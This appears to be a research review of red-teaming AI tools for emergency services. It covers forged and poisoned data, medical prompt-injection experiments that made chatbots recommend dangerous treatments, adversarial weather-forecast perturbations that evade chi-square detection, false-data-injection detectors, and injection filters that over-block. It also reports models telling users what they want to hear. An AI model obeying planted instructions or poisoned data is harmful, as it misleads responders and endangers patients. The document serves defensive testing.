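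The order of the two extracts mattered more than which model made the choice. Models picked the first extract about 73% of the time. They identified the genuine one in 82.3% of decisions when it came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered copy came first. A red team that always put the altered copy second would have concluded that the models were fairly good at spotting it.

The models did worst when the altered copy was missing a safety warning, choosing it 61.7% of the time, and best when it was labeled out of date, choosing it 11.9% of the time. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two extracts as equivalent in its explanation. The counts for each type of change add up to about 12,000, more than the total number of decisions, so the figures for each type are less reliable than the overall rate.

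Clear dates on evacuation plans and shelter lists might therefore help a model avoid old versions, but they would not stop a forger, who can write any date. In the experiment, the model also had to choose between two texts, whereas a real system might retrieve ten, or only the forged one.

False text can also reach a model through data poisoning, and a very small amount may be enough to make its answers more harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which false medical text made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard tests stayed the same.

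Some of the altered guidelines in the test by Omar and colleagues included an instruction to prefer the altered version. Models chose these versions 43.8% of the time, close to the overall rate, so the instruction seems to have had little effect.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, found that models followed planted instructions far more often. They added hidden instructions to conversations between a patient and a chatbot to make it recommend an unsuitable or dangerous treatment. Some instructions cited invented research. Across 12 medical situations and three small models, the attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. Without the attack, the chatbot gave the same kind of bad advice in four of 108. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the bad recommendation persisted after a later question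 about safety.

The researchers then tried their most dangerous situation five times on each of three leading models of 2025. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fifteen trials of one situation are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but they show that the weakness was not confined to small, cheap models.

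The two experiments differ in where the instruction appeared. Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious software had altered the patient's own message before it reached the chatbot, so the instruction appeared to come from the user, whose requests a model normally follows. A member of the public who hides an instruction in a damage report has no control over the duty officer's messages. A county could test both positions by putting the same harmless instruction, such as a request to end the briefing with a particular word, first in the officer's question and then in an incoming report.

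### What clinicians found in two hours

Automated attacks test only for the failures that their designers chose. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop that relied on professional experience instead. Its 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. They had about two hours to put questions that might come up at work to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. They were to act as well-meaning users, not attackers.

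The groups reported 32 prompts that had led to potentially harmful answers. The organisers sorted the failures into types, and some prompts fell under more than one:

| Type of failure | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Misreading an image | 6 |
| Inventing facts or references | 6 |
| Fixing on a misleading detail | 5 |
| Wrong medical knowledge | 5 |
| Telling users what they seem to want to hear | 4 |
| Leaving out important information | 3 |
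| Vague answers | 2 |
| Bias from non-medical training data | 2 |
| Wrong knowledge about rare or complex cases | 1 |
| Wrong order of priority | 1 |

Two of the prompts would make good tests for emergency software. One group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. A red team could give a damage-assessment tool the same photograph of a house twice, labelled as before and after a storm. Another group asked a Llama model which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, but gave a severity score for only one. The model assumed the other patient's score was lower and based its decision on that. An emergency tool might do the same with a district that has sent no casualty figures.

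The organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later. Across the models on which groups had reported failures, the same failure recurred in 27 of 37 retests. All three prompts that had made a model leave out important information did so again, but two of the five failures caused by a misleading detail did not recur on the model that had produced them. Three prompts caused the same failure in all five models in the retest, one of which was a smaller Llama model.

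A failure may disappear on a retest because the vendor updated the model or because the model's answers vary between runs, and one retest is not enough to tell which. The workshop also gives no failure rate, because participants recorded only bad answers. Its method would suit an emergency office with little money, since a few dispatchers and a technician could produce a first list of failures in an afternoon and then repeat each prompt many times.

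### Simulated callers as a test bed

A red team can use language models to simulate hundreds of calls, which would be too many for volunteers to act out. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model as the caller and another as the dispatcher. It covers 32 types of emergency from a national training curriculum for dispatchers. Its six types of caller include the patient, a bystander, a person who may have caused the emergency, someone who speaks the dispatcher's language poorly, and several callers at once, who may contradict one another.

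For each call, the system turns a hospital record into a background story and picks a plausible caller, so an unconscious patient is never chosen. After every exchange, a classifier identifies the type of emergency or reports that it lacks enough information. The dispatcher model then receives the matching instructions.

Four physicians with emergency training rated 100 simulated calls and judged that the dispatcher had contacted the right other services in 94% of them and given advice in 91%. No professional dispatchers rated the calls. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulation is highly realistic, but they asked the physicians only about the dispatcher's conduct, not whether the caller seemed real. The evidence that the callers were realistic is indirect. The team modelled their language on five real 911 transcripts, and software that classifies emotions found fear in 31% of what the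 callers said and sadness in 25%.

A red team could keep the simulated callers and replace the dispatcher model with the product it wants to test. It would record the facts of each emergency, then corrupt what reaches the product. In some calls it would delete the opening words or change a street name, and in others it would have one of several callers lie about the location. The team would then check the recorded facts to see whether the product sent help to the right place, and read the transcript to see whether it detected the contradiction.

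The callers would need some work first. Both models draw on the same medical reference material, which may make the callers easier to understand than frightened strangers. The simulation works entirely in text, so to test a product against the synthetic voices used in hoax calls, a team would have to generate the speech, add background noise and play it into the product's transcription software. Before relying on the callers, the team could mix the simulated transcripts with anonymised real ones and ask working dispatchers to tell them apart.

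## Records from deployed systems and real emergencies

Records of real emergencies show which faults arise unplanned and what consequences they have. They seldom contain a correct answer, whereas researchers who corrupt data in a laboratory know what the output should have been. The most detailed record comes from two hurricanes that struck Florida in 2024.

### Drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

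After Hurricane Debby in August (Category 1 at landfall) and Hurricane Helene in September (Category 4), a team from Florida State University flew drones for the state's emergency response. Researchers at Texas A&M University ran some of the images from each storm through a model that grades damage to buildings. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no earlier disaster response that used such a model on drone images.

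Mapping software first stitches the photographs into one map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. A separate dataset supplies the outline of each building. The model grades the damage pixel by pixel, and the software adds up the grades inside each outline to give the building a single label.

Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene. The researchers checked every output by hand before sending it to emergency managers. They have not yet measured how the labels affected the response.

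The deployment ran into four problems, none caused by an attacker. The longest delay came from getting the images out of the disaster area. The researchers could not run the model until about a day after they heard that a drone had taken images, so a faster model would have made almost no difference. Field crews had only limited satellite and mobile connections, and other work took priority over sending pictures. After one Helene flight, someone carried the finished map to the managers by hand, so the model could not run until the field teams had packed up.

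The poor connections also led to blurred images. To get a map of Dekle Beach out quickly, the field team shrank it until each pixel covered 25.3 centimetres of ground, compared with 1.65 centimetres in the sharpest Helene map. A person could still make out a partly collapsed building, but the model had learned from much finer images. The researchers judged its labels invalid and held them back. When they later ran the model on the full-size map, 82.6% of the labels differed from those for the shrunken one. The total of 415 buildings appears to include Dekle Beach, so managers probably received labels for fewer than that.

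The manual check worked here, but members of the research team did it, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that future deployments cannot count on having them.

Some managers could not use the results in their original format. During Debby, the field operation had one mapping specialist available at an emergency operations centre, and the work soon overwhelmed that person. In response, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. The remaining problem was misalignment between the images and the building outlines, and the two papers describe its effect differently.

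### How the 39.1% figure arose

The figure also comes from Dekle Beach, where the outlines on the full-size map were not aligned with the buildings. The researchers made 13 manual adjustments, which moved 46 outlines by an average of about 31 pixels. Drone images usually have pixels of 2 to 5 centimetres, so the outlines were probably off by between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The researchers then ran the model with the original outlines and again with the corrected ones. The labels differed for 39.1% of the buildings, which matches 18 of the 46.

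Manzini and colleagues restate this in the deployment paper as misalignment having "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%". The comparison cannot support that wording, because it set the two runs against each other and not against the true damage. A changed label may have gone from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong grade to another. If a is the share of buildings whose label went from right to wrong, and b the share whose label went from wrong to right, then

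loss of accuracy = a − b

Both shares are part of the 39.1% of labels that changed, so the loss on this map was at most 39.1 percentage points and could have been close to zero.

A test with known answers suggests a much smaller loss. The researchers measured the model's *macro F1* on 4,092 buildings from four other disasters. For each damage grade, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of buildings with that grade that the model finds. Macro F1 averages the result over all five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.175. The model scored 0.554 with aligned outlines and 0.524 with misaligned ones, a drop of about 5%. But an average over many maps can hide a bad one, and a large enough shift ruined the damage grades in the laboratory tests on satellite images.

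Forty-six buildings on one map are also too few to estimate a general rate. Even if they were an independent random sample, 18 changes would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%. Neighbouring outlines that shared an adjustment are not independent, so the real uncertainty is wider.

If moving the outlines by about a metre changes the grades of 18 of 46 houses, a manager could send search teams to different streets because of an error that few people at the operations centre would notice. Correcting the outlines by hand removes the error but delays the map.

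Agencies may not think to ask how a model was evaluated. When the researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system, only one question was about evaluation. The practitioners mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing work.

### AI in live emergency calls

In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti monitors every 911 medical call. When a caller seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, the software shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the fire department had used these prompts since December 2023 without telling callers. Dispatchers decide whether to transfer the call and can ignore a prompt without penalty.

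A wrong transfer can do serious harm because the city's usual ambulance response-time standards do not cover callers sent to the nurse line. In 2022 one woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and died without receiving care. The live prompts began in 2023, so they played no part in her case.

The public evidence on how well the prompts work is mostly a count of calls transferred to the nurse line. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director credited the technology with a 50% increase in these transfers. The department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Neither figure measures whether the right callers were transferred. The medical director had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but said in 2025 that they had not. He nevertheless considered the system validated and proposed using it for more serious calls.

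The department told Beekman it had no measures to share of whether AI improves outcomes for callers, and the city does not track how long nurse-line patients wait for ambulances. Earlier Danish research found that Corti's AI recognised cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers, but with more false alarms. A false alarm about cardiac arrest sends an unnecessary ambulance, so that result is of little use for judging Seattle's nurse line, where a mistaken prompt could delay an ambulance that a patient needs.

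*911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that New Orleans uses AI to answer 911 calls only when dispatchers are busy, and only calls from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. Callers with any other emergency go to a human. The city had already used the tool for two years when the *Shreveport Times* reported in July 2026 that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. The local 911 authority called the article highly inaccurate.

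These limits are sensible, since a crash on a busy road can prompt many calls about the same event, but they also suggest three cases a red team should try first. A man having a heart attack in a shop beside the crash would be inside the circle, so the tool would have to detect that his call is about something else. An inaccurate phone position could place a distant caller inside the circle, and a hoax report could create a circle where no crash has happened. The city does not appear to have published test results for these cases or for ordinary calls.

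*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an outside test of 911 translation software in an Ohio city of 900,000 people. Residents can text 911 in 55 languages, and the software translates their messages for the dispatcher. Two of the researchers visited the call centre in September 2025 with two colleagues. The colleagues tried texting in Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The software supported only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely text in, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

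These messages were ordinary, undamaged texts that the software could not handle. A tester who typed textbook sentences would have missed the problem. The trial was small and informal and produced no error rate. The software was still receiving updates, so it may work better now.

The centre's staff had received no evaluation data from their supplier, and nobody was measuring whether the translation service shortened response times, which was its stated purpose. No human translator checks the output during or after the exchange. The dispatcher sees the original message beside the translation but usually cannot read it. The person texting sees neither the translation nor the language the software detected, and gets no on-screen notice that software is translating. Both could therefore miss a fluent mistranslation.

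The centre already offers a safer option, human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Staff prefer voice calls and ask people who text whether they can safely phone instead. But one local news report presented the texting service as a replacement for interpreters, which could lead people to use the less reliable channel.

### False reports that people acted on

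In December 2025, after an earthquake in northern England, a picture spread on social media that appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains from crossing for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, which was intact. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), the hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

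Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public, according to *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament by the rail minister (Hendy, 2025). Its rules call for staff to slow or stop trains and inspect the site while checking the report against drivers' accounts, cameras and structural sensors, so it could stop the trains without first believing the picture. A hoax phone call might have caused much the same delay. The picture probably helped the hoax by making damage seem plausible just after an earthquake, and image software has made such pictures easy to produce.

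Nobody has established a motive. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, noted in mid-December that the image's origin remained unverified and that no formal investigation had begun. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the disruption to the hoax, not to a malfunctioning AI system. AI analysis helped expose the fake.

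Hoax emergency calls have a longer record. In February 2025 a US court sentenced Alan Filion, an 18-year-old Californian, to four years in prison. According to the Justice Department, he had made more than 375 hoax and threatening calls, some intended to send armed police to innocent people. He was targeting call-takers and police officers rather than triage software.

The evidence that AI will multiply such calls is still mostly prediction. *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (Reddish, 2025) describes a discussion exercise held in January 2025 with Fairfax County, Virginia, by the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group where Reddish worked. Beforehand, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were slightly worried or not worried at all that AI would disrupt their operations. By the end, most were significantly more worried and thought it could happen within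 six months. These are opinions rather than counts of calls, and participants gave the later ones after working through alarming scenarios. Reddish's example of a station officer's cloned voice ordering a fire engine across town is also hypothetical.

Other fabrications circulated widely enough to attract fact-checkers, but there is no sign that they changed an emergency response. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that a video of a bridge collapsing in Nepal's August 2026 floods was AI-generated. The following month, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a series of posts with maps of tremors across US states, many of them made with AI.

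### False images that AI tools endorsed

In one clear case from outside the emergency services, AI tools accepted a false disaster image as real. After an attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a carriage. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) records that the chatbot Grok told users the picture appeared to be genuine. An AI summary in Google Lens, an image search tool, described it as a still from a BBC news report and linked to a real BBC article about the attack.

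Those answers went to members of the public, and there is no evidence that police or ambulance crews relied on them. But a duty officer who receives a doubtful photograph and has no camera near the scene might also ask a chatbot whether it is real, and these answers show that the chatbot can be wrong. The Google Lens answer was particularly misleading because it named a reputable source that had not published the picture. Both products may have improved since, so an agency that allows such checks should test the current versions with its own fakes.

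No public record seems to show that anyone has redirected crews by corrupting the data used by an emergency service's AI. The known hoaxes deceived people rather than AI. The known failures of deployed emergency AI came from weak connections, shrunken images, misplaced outlines and unfamiliar ways of writing.

### Whether corrupting data is becoming a strategy

*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco with Sam Bresnick, November 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis could make corrupting data a military strategy, with potentially profound consequences for civilian users too. It notes that the US military uses a tool called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own systems. If commanders rely on software to analyse large amounts of data, an enemy who corrupts the data may be able to mislead them without breaking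 into the software.

There is good evidence that people are already trying this with political material. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, October 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 US states. Researchers believe its unknown operators designed it to make chatbots favour certain candidates. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes Russian operations that use fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia, and warns that AI systems may later retrieve the material. It considers the danger greatest in "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists. A disaster in a small town would fit that description in its first hours.

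There is less evidence from real emergencies. In 2023 FEMA saw accounts linked to China spreading rumours that a "weather weapon" had started the deadly fires on Maui, according to Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). Other accounts claimed that the agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. The foreign campaign targeted residents and the wider public, not an agency's software. The suspected tampering with temperature sensors at a Paris airport comes closer to corrupting an official data feed, though the apparent motive was to win bets on the weather.

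Probasco's argument is persuasive about what states have reason to do, and the election and Russian cases show that some groups now plan for AI readers. For emergency services, the argument is still a forecast. Emergency offices have been slow to adopt AI, so attackers have had few systems to target, and anyone attacking live data must also be ready when a disaster strikes. Wider adoption would give attackers more targets but do little to ease the timing problem, except for those who plant false material in advance.

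An emergency tool could also take in false data that was not intended for it. The fake tremor maps were probably made for human viewers, but software that summarises public posts would collect them along with real reports. An agency that connects its briefing tool to social media should therefore test it with fabricated posts now, even if it doesn't expect a hostile state to target it. Tests of elaborate attacks on sensors can wait until the agency has dealt with the faults already documented in the Florida and Ohio records.

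### Why nobody can say how often it happens

The known cases show that these failures occur and document the consequences of a few, such as 32 delayed trains or a day's wait for a damage map. They do not show how often the failures occur, because nobody knows what share of them people detect or how many calls and images the systems handled without trouble. Three recorded cases could mean three failures if people detect every one, or 300 if they detect one in a hundred.

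Some types of failure are also more likely to be detected than others. The Lancaster hoax was discovered because inspectors could check the bridge, but concealed damage would not have prompted an inspection. Data poisoning may be harder still to trace. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, points out that users may never see the original manipulation, only its later effects on an AI system's output. A short list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, although it doesn't show that they are common either.

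Accidental failures also go uncounted. The researchers could measure the disagreement at Dekle Beach because they later received the full-size map. An agency with only the shrunken file would have had nothing to compare it with. In the Ohio call centre, only someone who knew the language and read the exchange would notice a mistranslation.

The effect of false information on relief work as a whole is also unclear, and the *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), says it needs further research. Participants in a July 2025 IFRC workshop warned that misinformation confuses decision-makers as well as the public. They also warned that rumours spread when an organisation spends too long checking its facts before it speaks, a harm that incident records rarely include.

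Agencies could start counting errors by reviewing a random sample of past cases, including those that drew no complaint. In Seattle, clinicians could listen to several hundred recorded calls, some transferred to the nurse line and some not, without knowing what the software had suggested. In Ohio, fluent speakers could compare stored texts with their translations. Either review would give an error rate for ordinary use, which agencies cannot calculate from the incident reports.

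## Turning findings into detectors and fallback rules

After a red team finds a failure, someone has to change the software or the procedure around it, then check that the change works. The check has to include genuine data, because a rule that blocks false reports can block true ones too.

### One finding, from replay to retest

Suppose that in the invented flood exercise, the briefing tool lists the riverside care home as evacuated because a public post said so. The post also contained an instruction to the model to list it that way. The figures below are also invented.

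The team replays the same data 20 times, and the false claim appears in six briefings. To find the cause, the team removes the instruction from the post but leaves the claim, which still appears in five of 20 briefings. The main weakness is therefore that the tool gives a stranger's post as much weight as a crew's report, and a filter that looked only for hidden instructions would have left most of the problem in place.

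The team adds the case to a permanent test set, which the county reruns after every update. Each entry contains the incoming data and the correct output. The team writes variants with a different building, another language, or a phone call instead of a post. It also includes genuine messages in which the home's manager reports that everyone has left. The team withholds some variants from the vendor, whose engineers might otherwise fix only the examples they have seen.

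The county then adds a rule in ordinary program code, outside the language model. A briefing may list the home as evacuated only if its staff or a crew on site has confirmed this and a second source agrees. To decide how recent the confirmation must be, the county replays past floods with several time limits and counts how many true reports each would have delayed.

The fallback rule applies until confirmation arrives. The briefing lists the home as "not confirmed" and the duty officer phones it. If nobody answers within five minutes, a crew goes there. Finally, testers who know the new rule attack it with fresh cases, such as a false entry on the official status board.

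*Failure Analysis*, a red-team report on a small web tool, documents much of this process in a real project. The tool uses a language model to gather news about an evacuation and publishes a status page. The report lists 12 ways the tool could fail and names the automated tests that should catch each one. According to its item-by-item verdicts, the tests fully cover six failures, partly cover four and miss two: the scheduled update silently stopping and a new version failing to publish. The report's summary instead counts eight as fully covered, which would bring the total to 14. The report gives no results from live attacks, so it shows how to organise the tests but not how well the tool resists an attacker.

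### What each response catches

| Response | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Impossible or very unusual values | False values within the normal range |
| Consistency check | Readings that conflict with one another or with physics | False readings that fit together |
| Comparison with an independent source | A sensor stuck at a believable value, or a forged report | Errors that affect both sources |
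| Retraining on faulty examples | Faults similar to the examples | Different or much stronger faults |
| Input filter | Familiar forms of hidden instruction | New wording, and false claims that contain no instruction |
| Two sources before an all-clear | A single false report that danger has passed | Two sources that one attacker controls, or that copied the same mistake |

Range checks need little computing, and AI weather systems still use them. The system in *FuXiWeather2* rejects satellite brightness temperatures, a measure of radiation, outside 50 to 350 kelvin (about −223 to 77 °C). It then rejects any that are more than six standard deviations from the average for their band of latitude, or four for all other observations. The alterations that made GenCast forecast extreme wind were about 4% as large as the natural error, so they would easily pass such limits. The same limits might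 reject a genuine reading from the centre of a hurricane, where the pressure is far below the average for its latitude.

A range check can still expose a careless attacker. When Deng and colleagues altered GraphCast's starting data to move hurricane tracks, the false wind and sea-level pressure values stayed within the range seen in 285 genuine cyclones. But the height at which pressure falls to 500 hectopascals reached 6,460 metres in the altered data, compared with a genuine maximum of about 6,030. The researchers expect that an attacker could avoid detection by limiting the size of the changes.

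A second data source can help detect a blocked rain gauge. The gauge reports no rain, which is a normal value, so a range check cannot find the fault. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which compares four algorithms for detecting blocked gauges, notes that many quality-control methods use well-maintained reference stations or radar rainfall estimates. It also seeks methods that tolerate missing readings throughout the network, which detectors would need to do in a disaster.

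Weather centres can also check each observation against the short-range forecast they made a few hours earlier. Newer AI systems may not include this check. *OCELOT* (2026) describes a model that forecasts directly from observations. It screens them with range checks and the instruments' own quality flags, but doesn't compare them with an earlier forecast. A centre that adopted such a model could run the comparison separately.

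### What power grids show about consistency checks

Grid operators have long used consistency checks to find bad data. They take more measurements than they need to estimate the voltages across the network, so they can check whether the measurements agree. The usual check adds up the disagreements:

J = Σ (measured value − value implied by the estimate)² / σ²

where σ is the typical error of each meter. If the errors follow a bell curve, J follows a known pattern called the chi-square distribution. Operators flag the data when J exceeds a threshold that genuine data would pass, for example, 95% of the time.

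*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the standard residual-based check fails when false measurements obey the physics of the grid. In simulations, about 95% of the altered data passed, the same share as for genuine data. Tripling the size of the alteration lowered that share only to 92.4%. A detector that learned normal patterns from past data did slightly worse than the standard check.

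However, some false data fits better than genuine data does. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied attacks that use neural networks trained on past measurements. These networks learn the regular patterns but cannot predict each meter's random error, so their output has too little noise. In simulations of two grids, the median J was 4 to 44 times smaller for false data than for genuine data.

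The usual check flags only high values of J and caught at most 5% of these attacks. Without collecting new data or training a new model, the researchers caught 89% to 99% by also flagging unusually low values, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine data. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors caught no more than 6%, because they flag data far from normal and this data was unusually close to it.

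The method's detection rate fell to between 70% and 88% when the meters' errors did not follow a bell curve or were correlated with one another. A control centre that ran the method every five minutes would get about 12 false alarms a day. Liu and colleagues did not consider attackers who know about the method and adapt to it.

An emergency office could apply the idea to its river gauges. Real readings fluctuate a little, so a gauge that reports a perfectly smooth fall during a storm is worth checking by phone. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) makes the related argument that detection is difficult when attacker and defender work from the same measurements. Its method adds knowledge of how the grid is connected. In a flood, a maintenance log or a person on the bridge could provide similar independent knowledge.

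### The detection test in the GenCast study

Imgrund and colleagues used a chi-square test for excess noise in a grid to find out whether a weather centre could detect their alterations. The tester measures the variance s² of n errors and calculates (n − 1)s² / σ_b², where σ_b² is the variance of the natural errors. Without an attack, this value follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so an improbably high value suggests tampering. The researchers gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural variance is constant and perfectly known.

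The attacker's noise budget allows an increase of at most 0.25% in the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error in the short forecast used in data assimilation. To express that limit in degrees or metres per second, the researchers made one-step forecasts with GenCast and measured the globally averaged error for each variable.

For the detection test, the researchers removed the cap on noise and gave each attack as much as it needed to produce an extreme forecast. The table shows how often the test would detect each attack.

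| Attack method | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' method | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker, designed for robot controllers | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM, designed for image generators | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |

The new method needed so little noise that chance variation could hide it, whereas the older methods needed much more and were easier to detect. For one variable at n = 65,160 grid points with independent errors, the measured variance would typically differ from the true value by about √(2/n), or 0.55%, even without an attack. An attack just strong enough to produce extreme wind raises the variance by only about 0.16%.

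Pooling all five million values in the grid would reduce the chance variation to about 0.06% and make the same attack detectable. But the weather centre would need to know the natural variance about as precisely, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that it does not. Errors at neighbouring points are also correlated, so the five million values provide less information than independent ones would.

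The study does not report a false-alarm rate for the test. A test for increased variance should flag altered grids at least as often as clean ones, so the 0.20% result for rain implies a false-alarm rate no higher than about 0.2%. With two grids a day, that would be at most one or two false alarms a year. A looser threshold would catch more attacks, but a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about three false alarms a month.

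Imgrund and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that a test of total variance does not work against this attack, but not their broader conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defence. The attack depends on a precise pattern of alterations, and the test ignores where the alterations are and how they relate to one another. The power-grid study also shows that a different decision rule can make a failed statistic useful.

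Deng and colleagues had some success with a detector that learned the recurring patterns in genuine weather, rebuilt each new grid from them, and flagged grids that it rebuilt poorly. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of genuine scores, the detector caught an older attack every time but caught their own attack on only three of ten cyclones. They then gave more weight to the variables that their attack disturbed most, learning the weights from nine cyclones and testing them on the tenth, and repeated this for each cyclone.

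The adjusted detector caught eight of the ten attacks. At the 98th percentile it caught seven, up from one, but at the 99th it still caught none. It raised no false alarms on the ten clean cases, but ten cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The researchers did not retest the detector against an attacker who knew the new weights, so the improvement has been shown only for the kind of attack that supplied the examples.

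### Checking against physics-based forecasts

Since their statistical test failed, Imgrund and colleagues considered other defences, such as having a weather centre run a conventional physics-based model whenever the AI model forecasts an extreme event. The centre would keep the AI model's speed on ordinary days and might expose a fabricated storm.

They give two reasons why checking extreme AI forecasts against a second model is inadequate in the long term. If an attacker hides a real storm, the AI forecast shows nothing extreme, so nobody runs the second model. And if the two forecasts disagree, the AI forecast may still be correct, because AI models can predict some extreme events earlier and more accurately. In the recent case of Hurricane Isaias, the conventional models at first put the track too far west.

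A centre can answer the first objection by comparing the two forecasts every time, and many centres already run both kinds of model. Disagreement cannot prove an attack, which is the second objection, but an emergency manager can take precautions without proof. If one forecast brings a hurricane ashore in the county and the other does not, the manager can put shelter staff on standby while forecasters examine the data. The comparison fails if both models start from the same corrupted grid and make the same error.

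Imgrund and colleagues also considered training the AI model on attacked data, but they expect this to be too expensive or to reduce accuracy. They recommend testing new models against attacks during development. For safety-critical uses, they suggest accepting only data from trusted sources. This could make forecasts less accurate, and an attacker might still compromise one of those sources.

### Retraining on faulty examples

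Retraining has worked better for misaligned satellite images. Goudemant and Francesconi slowed the loss of accuracy by randomly shifting the later image by up to 150 pixels in each direction during training. This also improved the model's results on properly aligned images, raising its combined score for finding buildings and grading their damage from 58.2 to 60.7 out of 100. A version with an extra component for matching shifted features improved only from 57.1 to 57.2 on aligned images, but it handled large shifts better. An agency would need to know how badly its own images are usually misaligned before choosing between the two versions.

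This fix suits faults that engineers can simulate accurately. Shifting an image sideways in software closely resembles the effect of a slight error in a satellite's position. In the drone tests, simulated darkness imitated night less accurately, and retraining helped with the simulated images but hardly at all with real ones. The permanent test set should therefore include real faulty data whenever the agency can get it.

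### Filters for language models

Filters that look for prompt injection can fail by blocking harmless material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports tests on text that other programs return to a language model, such as search results or database records. False-alarm rates on this text ranged from 0% to over 90%. One filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless program outputs in one collection and 66.9% in another. In the first collection, its false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. An emergency office should therefore test a filter on its own gauge readings and status-board entries, even if the vendor reports good results on emails.

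Some developers instead train the language model itself to resist planted instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes one such method that made models refuse about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override". The test used only 61 texts, but the problem could be serious in an emergency, when a genuine message might well say "ignore the earlier closure of Mill Lane".

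Filters can also behave differently across languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested three filters that check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi, and put them to three chatbots. Each filter judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

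Changing only the policy's language should not have affected the filters' judgments, but Glider's score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. A filter based on GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on 10% to 21%. FlowJudge's score changed by at least two points on at most 3.3%, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, so its consistency may simply reflect leniency. Compared with a human reviewer, FlowJudge also overrated all three chatbots' Farsi answers more than their English ones.

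The reviewer helped run the study. The team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes may be random. Glider's explanations also included criticism of answers for terms that did not appear in them. When the chatbots gave inconsistent deadlines for appealing an asylum decision in Italy, FlowJudge's explanation described an answer as factual, although FlowJudge had no means of checking it. In an emergency, a filter like this could approve an answer that gives the wrong opening time for a shelter.

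Defences also look stronger when the attacks never change. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which the attacker observes the results and revises the attempt. On one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

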